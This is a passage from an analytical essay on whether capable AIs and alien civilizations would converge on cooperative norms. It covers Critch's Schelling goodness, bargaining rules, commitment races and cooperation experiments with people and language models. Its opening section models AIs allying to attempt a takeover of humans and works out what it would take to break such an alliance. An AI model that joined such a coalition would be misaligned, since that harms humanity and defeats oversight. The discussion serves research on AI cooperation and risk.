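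These arguments assume that the AIs can agree on terms. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that each side's strategy may have been the best one given what it knew, even if everyone regrets the conflict afterwards. Suppose an AI can get 50 of 100 units by asking for an equal split, or can demand 80. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival will give in, and expects to get 20 from a war otherwise, the demand yields 62 on average. It should therefore demand 80, despite a 30 per cent chance of a war that asking for an equal split would have prevented. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this problem unless it also removes the uncertainty.

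*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* also questions whether powerful agents would reason acausally at all. A decision theory can recommend the best choice by its own standard without helping its users gain resources, so competition may not favour those users.

Humans might still break up an alliance by offering one AI more than it expects from joining. Suppose a takeover has a 40 per cent chance of success and would give each of two AIs 50 units. An AI that would lose nothing if the attempt failed can expect 20 units from joining, so it should accept a guaranteed 25 for exposing the plan. But it would have to believe that the humans could deliver the 25 units, and its partner might respond by offering it a larger share.

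If the AIs did ally, this would be good evidence that capable agents with different goals can cooperate, but also evidence against the hope that their group would welcome everyone. Two AIs dividing 100 units get 50 each. If they admitted humans as equal partners and the total stayed the same, each share would fall to about 33, so humans would have to add at least 50 units for the AIs not to lose by including them. Stevens expects his cluster to value many kinds of mind, but such an alliance would value only those that contributed more than they received.

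### Acting as a member before contact

Stevens concludes that an agent should behave as a member of the cluster as soon as it sees that the cluster may exist. Oesterheld's argument and the argument from stronger strangers both partly support this, but they imply different behaviour. A stronger stranger can respond only to what it can find out, so an agent preparing to meet one should want a visible record of restraint. Oesterheld's argument applies even to actions no one will see and to civilizations in unreachable universes, but it gives a causal decision theorist no reason to act this way.

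Both arguments work best for restraint that requires little sacrifice. Leaving an inhabited planet alone might lower an agent's gains by 0.1 instead of 10, and the chance of a stronger stranger responding would then need to exceed only one in ten thousand. To justify giving away half its resources, the agent would need far better evidence about who the other members are and what they want. An agent that has never met them can reasonably leave inhabited planets alone now and wait before considering the larger sacrifice.

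Our civilization is weak and has few opportunities to exploit anyone beyond Earth, so joining early would mostly mean deciding how to behave once we were powerful. Bostrom suggests that the host might care more about what a later, more capable humanity does than about what we do today. But that later humanity might know it had no stronger neighbours and see no point in keeping our commitment. A commitment made now would matter only if we could build successors that kept it even after the uncertainty that justified it was gone.

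## Critch's argument that civilizations would agree on basic norms

A civilization that wants to behave well before it meets others needs some idea of what they would count as good behaviour. Critch's 2026 essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* proposes working this out for the most basic norms by treating a moral question as a coordination game.

### Turning a moral question into a guessing game

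Critch replaces the question "Is stealing good or bad?" with a question about how a population would answer it. Suppose every member had to answer "good" or "bad" separately, and it were common knowledge that all of them were trying to give the most common answer. Critch calls the answer that would be most common the Schelling answer for that population. If the population includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilization, it is the cosmic Schelling answer, and an act is Schelling-good if that answer is "good" and Schelling-bad if it is "bad".

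The new question can be easier than the old one. Someone who is asked "Is Asia big?" may wonder what to compare it with. If she only has to give the same answer as everyone else, she will say yes.

The claim that theft is Schelling-bad is a prediction about how this game would come out, not a claim that theft is bad or that every civilization thinks it is. Critch also uses "bad" in a weak sense, in which "stealing is bad" means only that theft counts against a plan, which might still be worth carrying out.

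The definition is circular, as Critch acknowledges, because each player is trying to guess the most common answer to a question about the most common answer. As with Gilbert's coloured buttons, either answer would work if everyone expected it, so the players need something else to choose between them. Critch calls this the base case, a fact so easy to recognize that each player can expect the others to start from it.

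### The meeting in Paris

Critch introduces the game with two people who have agreed to meet in Paris during the day tomorrow but haven't said where or when. In one version, the first person loses her phone and computer, and doesn't know whether her friend has sent directions that he expects her to have read. In another, phone and internet networks fail across the city, and this is common knowledge. Critch guesses that most people would choose the Eiffel Tower at noon in both versions but feel much more confident in the second, because each knows that the other is guessing too.

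He then adds ten randomly chosen people, all trying to end up where the largest part of the group goes. He expects this to make people even more confident. If the walk is long, greater confidence makes more of them willing to set out, which gives everyone else another reason to go. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect.

Suppose that 60 per cent of people would head for the Eiffel Tower and 40 per cent for Notre-Dame, that joining the largest group is worth 10 points, and that the walk subtracts 5 to 9 points, depending on the person. With only one other person to meet, going to the tower is worth at most 6 points on average before subtracting the walk, so only people with short walks would go. The other person is therefore likely to stay at home, which makes the trip worth even less, and in the end nobody goes.

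With 101 other people, there is about a 98 per cent chance that more of them will choose the tower than Notre-Dame. The trip is then worth about 9.8, so everyone should go. Even if only 51 of the others turned up, the chance would be about 93 per cent, and those who had stayed at home would have reason to join them.

But a large crowd helps only those who know which place most people prefer. Someone who wrongly believes that most people prefer Notre-Dame has a 60 per cent chance of missing a single friend, and a 98 per cent chance of missing the largest group among 101 people. One commenter, who has lived in Paris for most of his life, first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame. When he asked Google's Gemini, it suggested the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in French. Another reader would have tried an airport. Critch agrees that the Schelling answer depends on the population,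 and says that much of the hard work of moral reasoning is balancing the answers of the different populations one belongs to.

The participation effect also plays a smaller role in moral questions, which people can answer without travelling anywhere. Critch compares setting out for the tower to deciding to stop thinking and settle on an answer. He imagines a player who understands how 10 per cent of the population would answer and finds that 90 per cent of that group would say "bad". She might then expect others to notice the same pattern and follow it.

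Those answers give "bad" 9 per cent of the whole population and "good" 1 per cent, so "bad" needs about 46 per cent of the remaining players to win. This is a small but real advantage if she has no idea what those players think. It disappears if the minds she understands are unusual because they resemble hers.

### The case against stealing

Critch wants a definition of stealing that could apply to any civilization. He defines it roughly as taking resources from within the boundaries of an agent that can coordinate with others, without its permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. His argument has five steps:

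1. There is a short, general case for "stealing is bad". Anything that makes plans and maintains an internal structure needs some of its resources to stay where it expects them.
2. The case for "stealing is good" needs contrived conditions. If theft were openly encouraged, every part of a civilization would have to spend heavily on guarding its supplies from every other part.
3. This difference between the two cases is itself easy to notice.
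4. Players who notice it will expect others to notice it too, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer to give.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the cosmic Schelling answer.

The first step applies even to very simple systems. Chemical processes inside a bacterium must not interfere with one another too much, and computer programs that ignore rules about shared memory can crash. Critch adds that the argument doesn't assume private property, because a commune also needs stable expectations about who may use what.

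In his FAQ, Critch considers the objection that he has built his conclusion into the definition, since almost anyone would oppose something destabilizing that happens without permission. He replies that the starting argument has to be nearly trivial, or very different minds couldn't rely on one another to find it. He says the interesting part is how the game turns that simple argument into a confident shared answer.

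This is a fair defence of the method, but Critch's definition of stealing leaves a lot out. It excludes predation and parasitism that everyone involved can anticipate. By the same reasoning, an empire that took a tenth of its neighbour's harvest on a fixed date every year might not be stealing, because the neighbour would know what to expect. Civilizations could therefore agree that stealing is bad and still collect tribute.

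### Norms that also work between groups

Many societies punish theft among their own members but celebrate theft from outsiders. Critch's answer relies on norms he calls scale-invariant, which help at every level of organization: among the members of a group, among groups, and among groups of groups. A rule against stealing could help individuals live in a city, cities form a civilization, and civilizations form something larger. Such norms should support bigger populations, so more members of the cosmic population would favour them.

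Critch makes a similar argument for trade that helps each party survive, grow or reproduce. Resources rarely start out where they are most useful, so some exchange is almost always beneficial, and a civilization that discouraged it would be depriving its own parts of resources they need. Some trades benefit both parties but harm others, so he claims only that mutually beneficial trade is good when all else is equal.

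One commenter thinks "Is stealing bad?" combines two questions that a civilization of raiders would treat separately. The raiders might expect everyone to agree that stealing from one's own group is bad and that stealing from outsiders is good. Critch replies that theft between groups is just theft at the next level up, where the groups are members of something larger. He suspects that if the question were whether it is better to steal from one's own group or from outsiders, the cosmic answer might be outsiders, though he isn't sure how often stealing from them would start wars.

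The reply assumes that a larger system exists, or that lacking one holds the raiders back. Competition among many groups could weed out those whose members rob one another, but weeding out civilizations that rob other civilizations would require many alliances of civilizations, competing for long enough to make a difference. The commenter also points out that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales. In simulations by Efferson and colleagues, cooperation usually evolved within groups and stopped at their borders, so cooperation at one level doesn't ensure cooperation at the next.

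Critch could answer that raiders only need to understand the argument, regardless of how they act. This is probably right if the raiders accept his wording of the question. But the two-part version is also easy to think of, and players who preferred it would be trying to match answers to a different question.

### Recognizing a norm and following it

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* distinguishes three attitudes a civilization can have toward a norm. It recognizes the norm if it can tell that the population would give that norm as its answer. It endorses the norm if it tells its own members or others that the norm is good. It adheres to the norm if it makes some real effort to follow it. A hypocritical civilization recognizes and endorses a norm but does not adhere to it.

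Critch describes communities where he grew up in which most people were having premarital sex, yet everyone would have known to answer "bad" on a survey about it if the aim was to match their neighbours' answers. He also imagines a cosmic population in which about 1 per cent adhere to the norm "X is good", almost nobody adheres to "X is bad", and the rest have no norm about X. If agents can fairly easily work out that "X is good" is the more useful norm, "good" could still be the cosmic Schelling answer.

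This makes the argument easier to defend, but much less useful for predicting behaviour. Suppose a guard costs 5 and would prevent a theft of goods worth 100. Hiring the guard is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above 5 per cent, even if every thief knows that stealing is Schelling-bad. A civilization deciding whether to leave its stores unguarded needs to know how many strangers follow the norm, and the argument includes no estimate of that.

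Critch gives separate reasons for following the norms. An agent that follows simple, widely recognizable norms is easier to cooperate with, and it avoids continually spending resources on hostile relations. Observers might also judge our civilization by how it behaves now. These reasons are strongest for an agent that others can watch and whose cooperation they want.

The forum contributor Habryka asked why he should care about the cosmic answer. He suggested that the question of whether to follow the cosmic answer or one's own moral sense also has a cosmic answer, which is to follow one's own moral sense, because the argument for that is simpler. Critch largely agreed. He wants people to treat cosmic norms as one consideration among others, and he thinks it is itself Schelling-good for civilizations to keep their own distinctive values as well.

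A Schelling answer can also be terrible. Another critic gives the example of people in a dictatorship who have to say what should happen to an opponent of the regime. They might say execution because it is the safe answer and the one they expect from one another, even if most of them privately disagree. Distant civilizations would find it harder to intimidate one another, but the critic thinks that if they can affect each other at all, they can probably threaten each other too.

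### When the simple argument is wrong

Simple arguments make good starting points because many players can find them, but most of the population may have a better argument that is harder to find. Critch considers a population that would answer an ordinary moral question, before any attempt to match, as follows:

| Share of the population | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Good | Simple |
| 20% | Bad | Simple |
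| 70% | Good | Complex |

A newcomer who knows only the simple reasons sees "bad" ahead by two to one, although "good" has 80 per cent support. Critch says this newcomer might wrongly name "bad" as the focal point. He sees a case for "good" winning if successful civilizations are better at understanding complex arguments, but he doesn't consider this settled.

The outcome depends on what the 70 per cent who know the complex argument believe about one another. If they all trust the others to have found it, they say "good" and win easily. If they all think the others know only the simple arguments, they switch to "bad", which then gets 90 per cent. Assuming that the other 30 per cent keep to their original answers, "good" wins only if more than about 57 per cent of those who know the complex argument still say "good". So even a civilization that understands the moral question perfectly may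 have to guess how well the others understand it.

The same possibility applies to the argument about stealing. Critch admits he can't rule out a longer argument, perhaps one that only larger civilizations could examine, that would support a different answer. He speculates that a proof might one day cover arguments of every length, but he doesn't offer one.

### Whose answers count

The meaning of "most common" depends on how one counts. Critch sometimes weights civilizations by population. A commenter argues that if civilizations are instead weighted by the resources they command, Critch gives too little weight to bacteria and to singletons that have consumed their home planets. A singleton is a single agent that controls everything around it, so it may have nobody to steal from.

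Suppose 90 civilizations each have many independent members and 1 unit of resources, while 10 singletons have 20 units each. The civilizations with many members make up 90 per cent of the total by number but only 31 per cent by resources. A singleton that worked through the game might still answer "bad" because it expected the others to, but it would first have to guess which way they were counting.

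Critch suggests that a civilization could start with its own idea of a very general population and ask what the beings in it would consider a very general population. It could then average their answers to get a new population and repeat the process. He thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that "stealing is bad" would hold at every stage, provided nobody had chosen the starting population to favour one answer.

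Another commenter worries that repeating this process would eventually leave only solipsists, who think that nobody else counts. For example, a population might be half pluralists, who want an equal mixture of pluralists and solipsists, and half solipsists, who want only solipsists. Averaging their views would reduce the pluralists' share to 25 per cent after one round, 12.5 per cent after two and about 0.05 per cent after ten. If the pluralists gave solipsists a weight of only 1 per cent, the pluralists' share would shrink more slowly but still approach zero.

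Critch replies that civilizations survive and grow better when their members recognize that others exist and do useful things. That is a reason to expect few solipsists at the start, but it doesn't stop them from taking over in the averaging, because pluralists give solipsists weight without receiving any in return. The process would need a rule for discounting views like theirs, and civilizations would have to agree on that rule too.

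### Whether other minds would ask the question

Critch accepts that we might be projecting our own intuitions onto imaginary aliens. To guard against this, he mainly asks what norms any civilization would need in order to function, rather than what particular aliens might value. He also recommends looking for cases where the cosmic answer would conflict with popular opinion. As one such case, he suggests that it is probably Schelling-good to acknowledge that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, though he is much less confident about this than about killing.

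Many of his readers already agree with most of his other verdicts. For example, he speculates that it is Schelling-bad to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man, though he admits this is harder to argue because it involves human biology and history. We would expect this agreement if the method worked, but also if he were projecting. In *Dialogue*, a discussion of whether goodness is a concept that different minds would naturally discover, one speaker argues that neither people nor language models have found such a concept yet, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar experience. Contact between civilizations would be very far outside that experience.

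The forum writer Wei Dai doubts that theft would be a prominent question in other civilizations. When he writes software with AI agents, he regularly shuts down those that go wrong and reclaims the resources he gave them. He imagines a civilization whose countless agents all serve one superintelligence, which took over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war. Such a civilization might approve of taking without asking because waiting for permission is wasteful, or it might never think of this as a moral matter. He concludes that our concern with theft depends on living among agents whose values we can't align with our own.

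Critch answered that he had started with a mathematical question, how to describe what separates an agent from its surroundings, rather than with human morality. He noticed that agents last only where others tend to respect their boundaries, and "stealing" was the nearest English word for taking something across such a boundary. He also pointed out that the players' wish to match is part of an imagined game, so the argument doesn't require any real civilization to play it.

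That answers the objection that Critch assumes everyone is asking the same question, but a convention affects behaviour only if the parties think about it. A civilization could turn countless moral questions into this game, and two civilizations that picked different ones could not coordinate on an answer. Boundaries are a plausible topic for both to think of, since any two civilizations that meet will have a boundary between them.

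### Beings without the power to object

Wei Dai's counterexample about coding agents also raises the problem of whether the norm protects the weak. One reader suggested that shutting the agents down isn't stealing in Critch's sense, because they currently have no resource boundaries to violate. This removes the counterexample, but a powerful civilization could apply the same reasoning to us. If it never recognized our claim to Earth, it could take the planet and still agree that stealing is bad.

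The same reader finds it plausible that agents should respect the boundaries of others somewhat weaker than themselves, but would need a better argument to extend this to grass. Critch thinks the norm does apply to grass, only much more weakly, and that people should say the value of grass is near zero rather than exactly zero. This difference may not help a weak civilization much. If a much stronger one valued our survival at 1 and the materials in our planet at 1,000, its respect for us would be real but too weak to ever change what it did.

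Another commenter proposes that the cosmic answer might favour exploiting beings who have no power and no powerful friends. Critch speculates that it wouldn't, because most beings would want a kind of insurance against becoming powerless themselves, and would expect others to want it too. He is less sure of this than of the answer on stealing, and he doesn't claim to know how many civilizations would show mercy. The commenter expects the most powerful aliens we meet first to be expansionists with little interest in universal sympathy.

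### How much the two answers leave open

Players in Critch's game can't say "it depends" or "we don't have that concept". He argues that one answer will almost certainly win, even if we don't know which, because a tie would need something to hold the result at precisely 50 per cent.

This is true, but a narrow majority would be almost useless for coordination. If 50.1 per cent of the population said "good", two randomly chosen members would give the same answer 50.0002 per cent of the time, barely more often than if they had tossed coins. Critch allows that agreement might level off well short of 100 per cent. A civilization that wants to rely on a norm therefore needs to know how large the majority is, as well as which side has it.

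Even if all civilizations agreed on a basic norm, most practical disputes would remain open. Critch says he doesn't expect easy agreement about exceptions such as war, self-defence and emergencies. Suppose two civilizations both count theft as a reason against a plan, but one gives it a weight of 10 and the other 1,000. If their stars are dying and a neighbour's fuel is worth 100 to each, the first will steal it and the second won't, although both gave the cosmic Schelling answer.

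## Disagreement over which cooperative convention to adopt

Agents that recognize the same basic norms and want to cooperate still need a bargaining rule to pick one of the many divisions of the gains that could be stable.

### One division and three rules

Suppose A and B can share a resource if they agree on a division, and get nothing if they don't. A receives a share x and values it at x. B values the remainder at the square root of 1 − x, so its first units matter much more to it than later ones. A quarter of the resource is worth 0.25 to A but 0.5 to B. Three well-known rules divide it as follows:

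| Rule | A's share and value | B's share | B's value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.577 | 1.244 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 1.236 |
| Largest sum | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

John Nash's rule, from 1950, picks the division with the largest product of the two parties' gains compared with no deal. He derived it from four requirements, which only this rule meets in problems like this one. No other deal should be better for both parties, and swapping the parties' positions should swap their payoffs. The units used to measure each party's values shouldn't matter, and removing unchosen options shouldn't change the result.

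Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky dropped the last requirement in 1975. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the highest value it could get from any deal. Here that maximum is 1 for each party, so the rule makes their values equal. If B can't receive more than half of the resource, Nash's division stays the same, since neither rule gave B that much. But B's maximum value falls from 1 to 0.707, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises A's share to 0.732.

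In return, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule prevents a party from losing when its own options improve. Suppose A and B can get 0.75 each, or 1 for one and nothing for the other, or a lottery over these deals. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both choose 0.75 each. A discovery then makes it possible for A to get 1 and B 0.7. Nash's rule switches to this deal because the product of the two payoffs is larger. This leaves B worse off, even though B could now get at least as much as before for any given payoff to A. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses a lottery to give each about 0.77.

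The simpler aim of maximizing the sum is to create as much value as possible, regardless of who receives it. The rule only makes sense if A's and B's values are on a common scale.

The totals in the table differ by only about 1 per cent, but agents that follow different rules can lose everything. If A demands the 0.75 that maximizes the sum, and B demands the 0.382 that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it, the demands add up to 1.132 and both get nothing. Both meant to cooperate, and either rule would have given each a value of at least 0.5. They would have avoided the clash if each had followed the rule that favoured the other, but agents may well find the rule that favours them more persuasive.

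### Learning agents with different ideas of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether separately trained AI agents would fail in this way. One of its games is a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach gives the larger sum, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Choosing between the two by a coin toss that both players can see gives the largest Nash product, since the players then average 3 and 1.5.

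In another game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. They can collect some coins only by stepping on them together. Always doing this produces the largest total, but one player benefits more. Each of the other coins is available only to the player of the same colour. A fairer arrangement lets the disadvantaged player take some of these without retaliation.

For comparison, Stastny and colleagues used two games with one obvious way to cooperate, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin game. They trained agents in pairs, then matched each agent with one from a separate training run. Under one learning method, agents took account of how their partners were learning. Under the other, they aimed for a chosen standard of fairness and punished partners who departed from it.

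Agents from separate runs usually cooperated in the two comparison games. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together when they shared a standard, and much worse when they didn't. Stastny and colleagues scored results in the bargaining coin game from 0 (failed cooperation) to 1 (the best outcome by either standard). Agents that maximized the sum of payoffs scored 0.82 with each other, but 0.12 with agents that also took equality into account. Some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

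The researchers then designed agents that could switch standards. If such an agent detected that its partner was following another acceptable standard, it picked again from its own list instead of punishing the partner. When agents that maximized the sum met these flexible agents, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69. In Bach or Stravinsky, cooperation failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

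But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn one's standard. Stastny and colleagues show that this is a general trade-off, since an agent that can reach efficient outcomes with partners following different standards is open to exploitation. Flexible agents may also disagree about how to resolve disagreements, so they need a shared convention for choosing between conventions.

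These were small systems that couldn't negotiate, and the researchers had deliberately given some of them conflicting standards. The failures therefore don't show that more capable agents would fail as often. The trade-off is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the agents being unintelligent.

### Why thinking longer can be a disadvantage

Agents might avoid such clashes by learning about each other before deciding what to demand, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that they may have a reason to decide first. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver must then swerve or crash.

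The same can happen in the division example. If B learns that A has irrevocably committed to demanding 0.75, B does best to accept 0.25, since the alternative is nothing. If A learns that B has committed to 0.382, A does best to accept 0.618. Each gains by committing before it learns what the other has done, but if both do so, they get nothing.

Suppose that if A waits, B will commit to demanding 0.382 and A will get 0.618. A then does better by demanding 0.75 without looking than by waiting if the chance that B is also committing without looking is below about 18 per cent. If A demands 0.95, the threshold rises to about 35 per cent, because A stands to gain more and B would still rather accept 0.05 than get nothing.

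Whether one agent commits "before" another depends on how much each has worked out about the other when it commits, not necessarily on clock time. An agent that keeps thinking may discover a commitment by the other agent that it would do best to give in to. If the other agent can predict this, it has a reason to make that commitment. Agents would do better as a group if they all thought longer, but each may do better by stopping early.

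*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example similar to the worked division. Two AIs each commit to punishing bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash share as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky share. Years later they meet and go to war. In the worked division, they would be fighting over less than 5 per cent of the resource.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not prevent this, because agents may commit before they have thought enough to foresee the danger and make better commitments. He expects AIs to make binding commitments more easily than people do, because they can alter their own code, but he isn't certain that commitment races will be a major problem.

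*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum essay about artificial superintelligence, proposed that agents could resist this pressure by not simulating each other until they had committed. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and the essay now claims only that its method could keep slightly incompatible commitments from ending in disaster.

Agents could also discourage the race by refusing to reward anyone who commits first in order to exploit them. But they would then have to distinguish exploitation from a reasonable demand, and Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war because they disagreed about which demands were reasonable.

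### Rejecting unfair offers some of the time

A gentler response is to reject unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. *Ultimatum Game* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2016) considers a single encounter in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the responder can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A responder known to accept anything above zero will receive very little, but one who rejects everything below $5 will get nothing from a proposer who sincerely believes that $4 is fair.

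Yudkowsky's solution is to accept an offer of $4 with a probability just below 5/6. The proposer would keep $6 if the offer were accepted, so it expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount it would get from an equal split. For an offer of $1, the probability has to be just below 5/9. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains that this removes the advantage of making an unfair offer without destroying all of the proposer's potential gain, which matters because the offer may be an honest mistake.

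In the worked division, suppose A proposes to keep 0.75 and B thinks A should get 0.618. B should accept with a probability just below 82 per cent. A's expected payoff is then slightly less than 0.618 and B's is about 0.41. If both had insisted on their own division, neither would have got anything.

A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* isn't convinced that Yudkowsky's policy would prevent threats, and imagines a rock with "$9" painted on it. A responder who makes the best of the situation takes the remaining $1. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the rock averages slightly less than $5, but the responder averages only about 56 cents. Rejecting is worthwhile if it discourages future demands for $9, but it can't discourage a demand that someone fixed without knowing about the policy.

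Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* applies a similar idea to negotiation. Suppose two agents get 8 each without a deal. A thinks that 12 each is fair, and B thinks that 11 for A and 13 for B is fair. They could settle on 10 for A and 11 for B. Both do better than with no deal, but each gets less than under either idea of fairness, so neither gains from having an unusual one.

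One commenter on the essay suggests giving each agent what the other considers fair for it, which would be 11 for A and 12 for B. This is better for both. In the worked division, A would get 0.618 and B 0.25, leaving only 0.132 unused. But an agent's own payoff would then no longer depend on what it considers fair for the other, so it could threaten to name a tiny share for the other and lose nothing by carrying out the threat.

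These methods allow agents with different conventions to cooperate some of the time, but the losses grow with the disagreement. If a proposer sincerely believes it deserves $9, more than 44 per cent of its offers will fail. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent already has a way to identify a fair outcome, and he calls this part of the solution "magical". *Cooperative Oracles* makes the idea more formal by giving each player a set of outcomes it considers fair, but the players still need a way to determine those sets.

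### Making conflict less destructive

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed keeping the parties' demands the same and changing what happens when those demands conflict. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents act that leaves every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, whatever strategies they started with. Suppose A and B would fight over 100 units of territory, A would win 60 per cent of the time, and the war would destroy 20 units. A expects 48 units from the war and B expects 32. If they instead hold a lottery for the undamaged territory with the same odds, A expects 60 units and B expects 40.

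A related idea is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal, something harmless that it treats as important so that others threaten that instead of what it really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld first proposed this in unpublished work in 2016.

The lottery is better than the war for both sides, but having it available may change what they demand. Without it, B should accept a peaceful offer of 35 units, since it expects only 32 from fighting. With the lottery, B expects 40 from refusing, so it should turn down the offer, and A then gets 60 on average instead of 65. The lottery is sure to be an improvement only if both sides keep the strategies they would have used without it, and agents that foresee the lottery may choose different ones.

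They also have to choose among many possible improvements. In the war example, they could save the 20 units by giving A 68 and B 32, or A 48 and B 52, and they would disagree about which was better. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two players want to schedule a meeting in one of three slots. The first slot gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If each player insists on its favourite, they don't meet and both get nothing. Their programs can detect this and renegotiate. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and if the sets overlap, both use the same procedure to choose one from the overlap.

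The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, players can each guarantee themselves at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the scheduling game. One assumption is that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate in this way. But the guarantee can be worth nothing. In the worked division, giving everything to either A or B is efficient, so the lowest efficient payoff for each is zero, which is what they get without a deal.

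Renegotiation also requires coordination. The programs have to recognize each other as able to renegotiate, and they need the same procedure for choosing from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players have no reason to prefer one procedure to another, because they can get the same results under any of them by changing which outcomes they accept. If so, the players only need to choose the same procedure, which is easier than bargaining, but agents that have never communicated could still choose differently.

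### Whether one rule would stand out

Someone who expects convergence could reply that intelligent strangers would rule out most of these conventions. If two agents are in the same position, any rule that treats them alike will give them equal payoffs, at least if they can use a shared lottery. Impartiality can also settle some unequal cases. Stastny and colleagues compare payoffs of 15 and 10 with payoffs of 1 and 11. No reasonable impartial standard favours the second outcome, so an agent that insisted on it could hardly claim to disagree honestly about fairness.

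Strangers also have a good reason to avoid rules that depend on a common scale for their values. An agent's choices show which options it prefers and what risks it would take for them, but doubling all its values would leave those choices unchanged. If B's values are doubled in the worked division, maximizing the sum gives B everything, while equalizing the two gains raises A's share to 0.828. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky divisions stay the same, which makes those rules better candidates for a convention among very different minds.

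Simplicity doesn't clearly favour either Nash's rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, since "maximize the product of the gains" and "give each party the same fraction of its best possible gain" are about equally short. Someone who thinks that removing unchosen options shouldn't change the outcome will find Nash's rule more natural, while someone who thinks that better options should never hurt a party will prefer Kalai-Smorodinsky. But the two rules often give similar results, and agents that used probabilistic rejection would lose little by disagreeing about which to follow.

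There is more room for disagreement about the situation to which they apply the rule. The following table shows A's share under different descriptions of the worked division:

| Description | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally described | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.75 |
| B's values count double | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0 |
| B gets a value of 0.5 without a deal | 0.411 | 0.406 | 0.75 |
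| B counts as two parties | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If B has something worth 0.5 to fall back on, A's share under Nash's rule drops by about a quarter of the resource, which is five times the original gap between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky shares. Civilizations could easily disagree about whether they would leave each other alone or go to war without a deal, and the stronger side would probably do better if both treated war as the no-deal outcome. Either rule also gives an agent a reason to make the no-deal outcome worse for the other side, for instance through threats.

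The last row assumes that B is two parties, each of which values its share at the square root of that share. All three rules then happen to give A half. But if A treats B as one party, it claims 0.667 under Nash's rule. If the two parties claim a quarter each under the same rule, the claims again add up to more than the whole.

With a hundred such parties, Nash's rule would leave A only about 2 per cent. A civilization might therefore gain by presenting itself as many independent parties, while its neighbour might gain by insisting that it is only one. Copies of a single AI are especially hard to count, because they might be one party while they share an aim and many once their aims diverge.

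## Whether more capable agents cooperate more

Stevens expects cooperation to grow with intelligence, all the way up to superintelligent civilizations. Nobody can test that directly, but researchers have compared people with different intelligence test scores, and language models of different capability, in many of the games that the argument relies on.

### People sorted by intelligence

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested students' abstract reasoning and put higher and lower scorers into separate groups that were otherwise very similar. Each group played repeated games among its own members. The main game was a prisoner's dilemma with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. With the usual payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation once that chance reaches 50 per cent.

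Higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups of students started out cooperating at similar rates. With experience, cooperation rose towards its maximum in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the lower-scoring ones. Conscientiousness and agreeableness also affected cooperation, but only for a while.

Intelligence made little difference in the stag hunt or in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. Proto and colleagues found that intelligence had a strong effect when players had to weigh a short-run gain against a long-run loss, a trade-off that the stag hunt lacks.

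This supports Stevens in cases where agents have a continuing relationship to protect, but it doesn't support the idea that intelligent agents more easily agree on one of several conventions. The battle of the sexes is the closest test of that idea, and the higher-scoring groups had no clear advantage in it.

The students also had partners about as able as themselves. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell, and the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In a battle of the sexes with fairly equal payoffs, coordination suffered because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. A powerful civilization that met a weak one would probably notice the difference, so this experiment may be the closer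 comparison.

### Models that reason before they answer

The results for language models look worse for Stevens, at least at first. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and can keep them or give them to a partner, who receives double. Both end up with 200 if both give, and with 100 if both keep. Their public goods game has four players and doubles whatever they contribute. Each model played a single round of each game 100 times, and cooperated this often:

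| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% |
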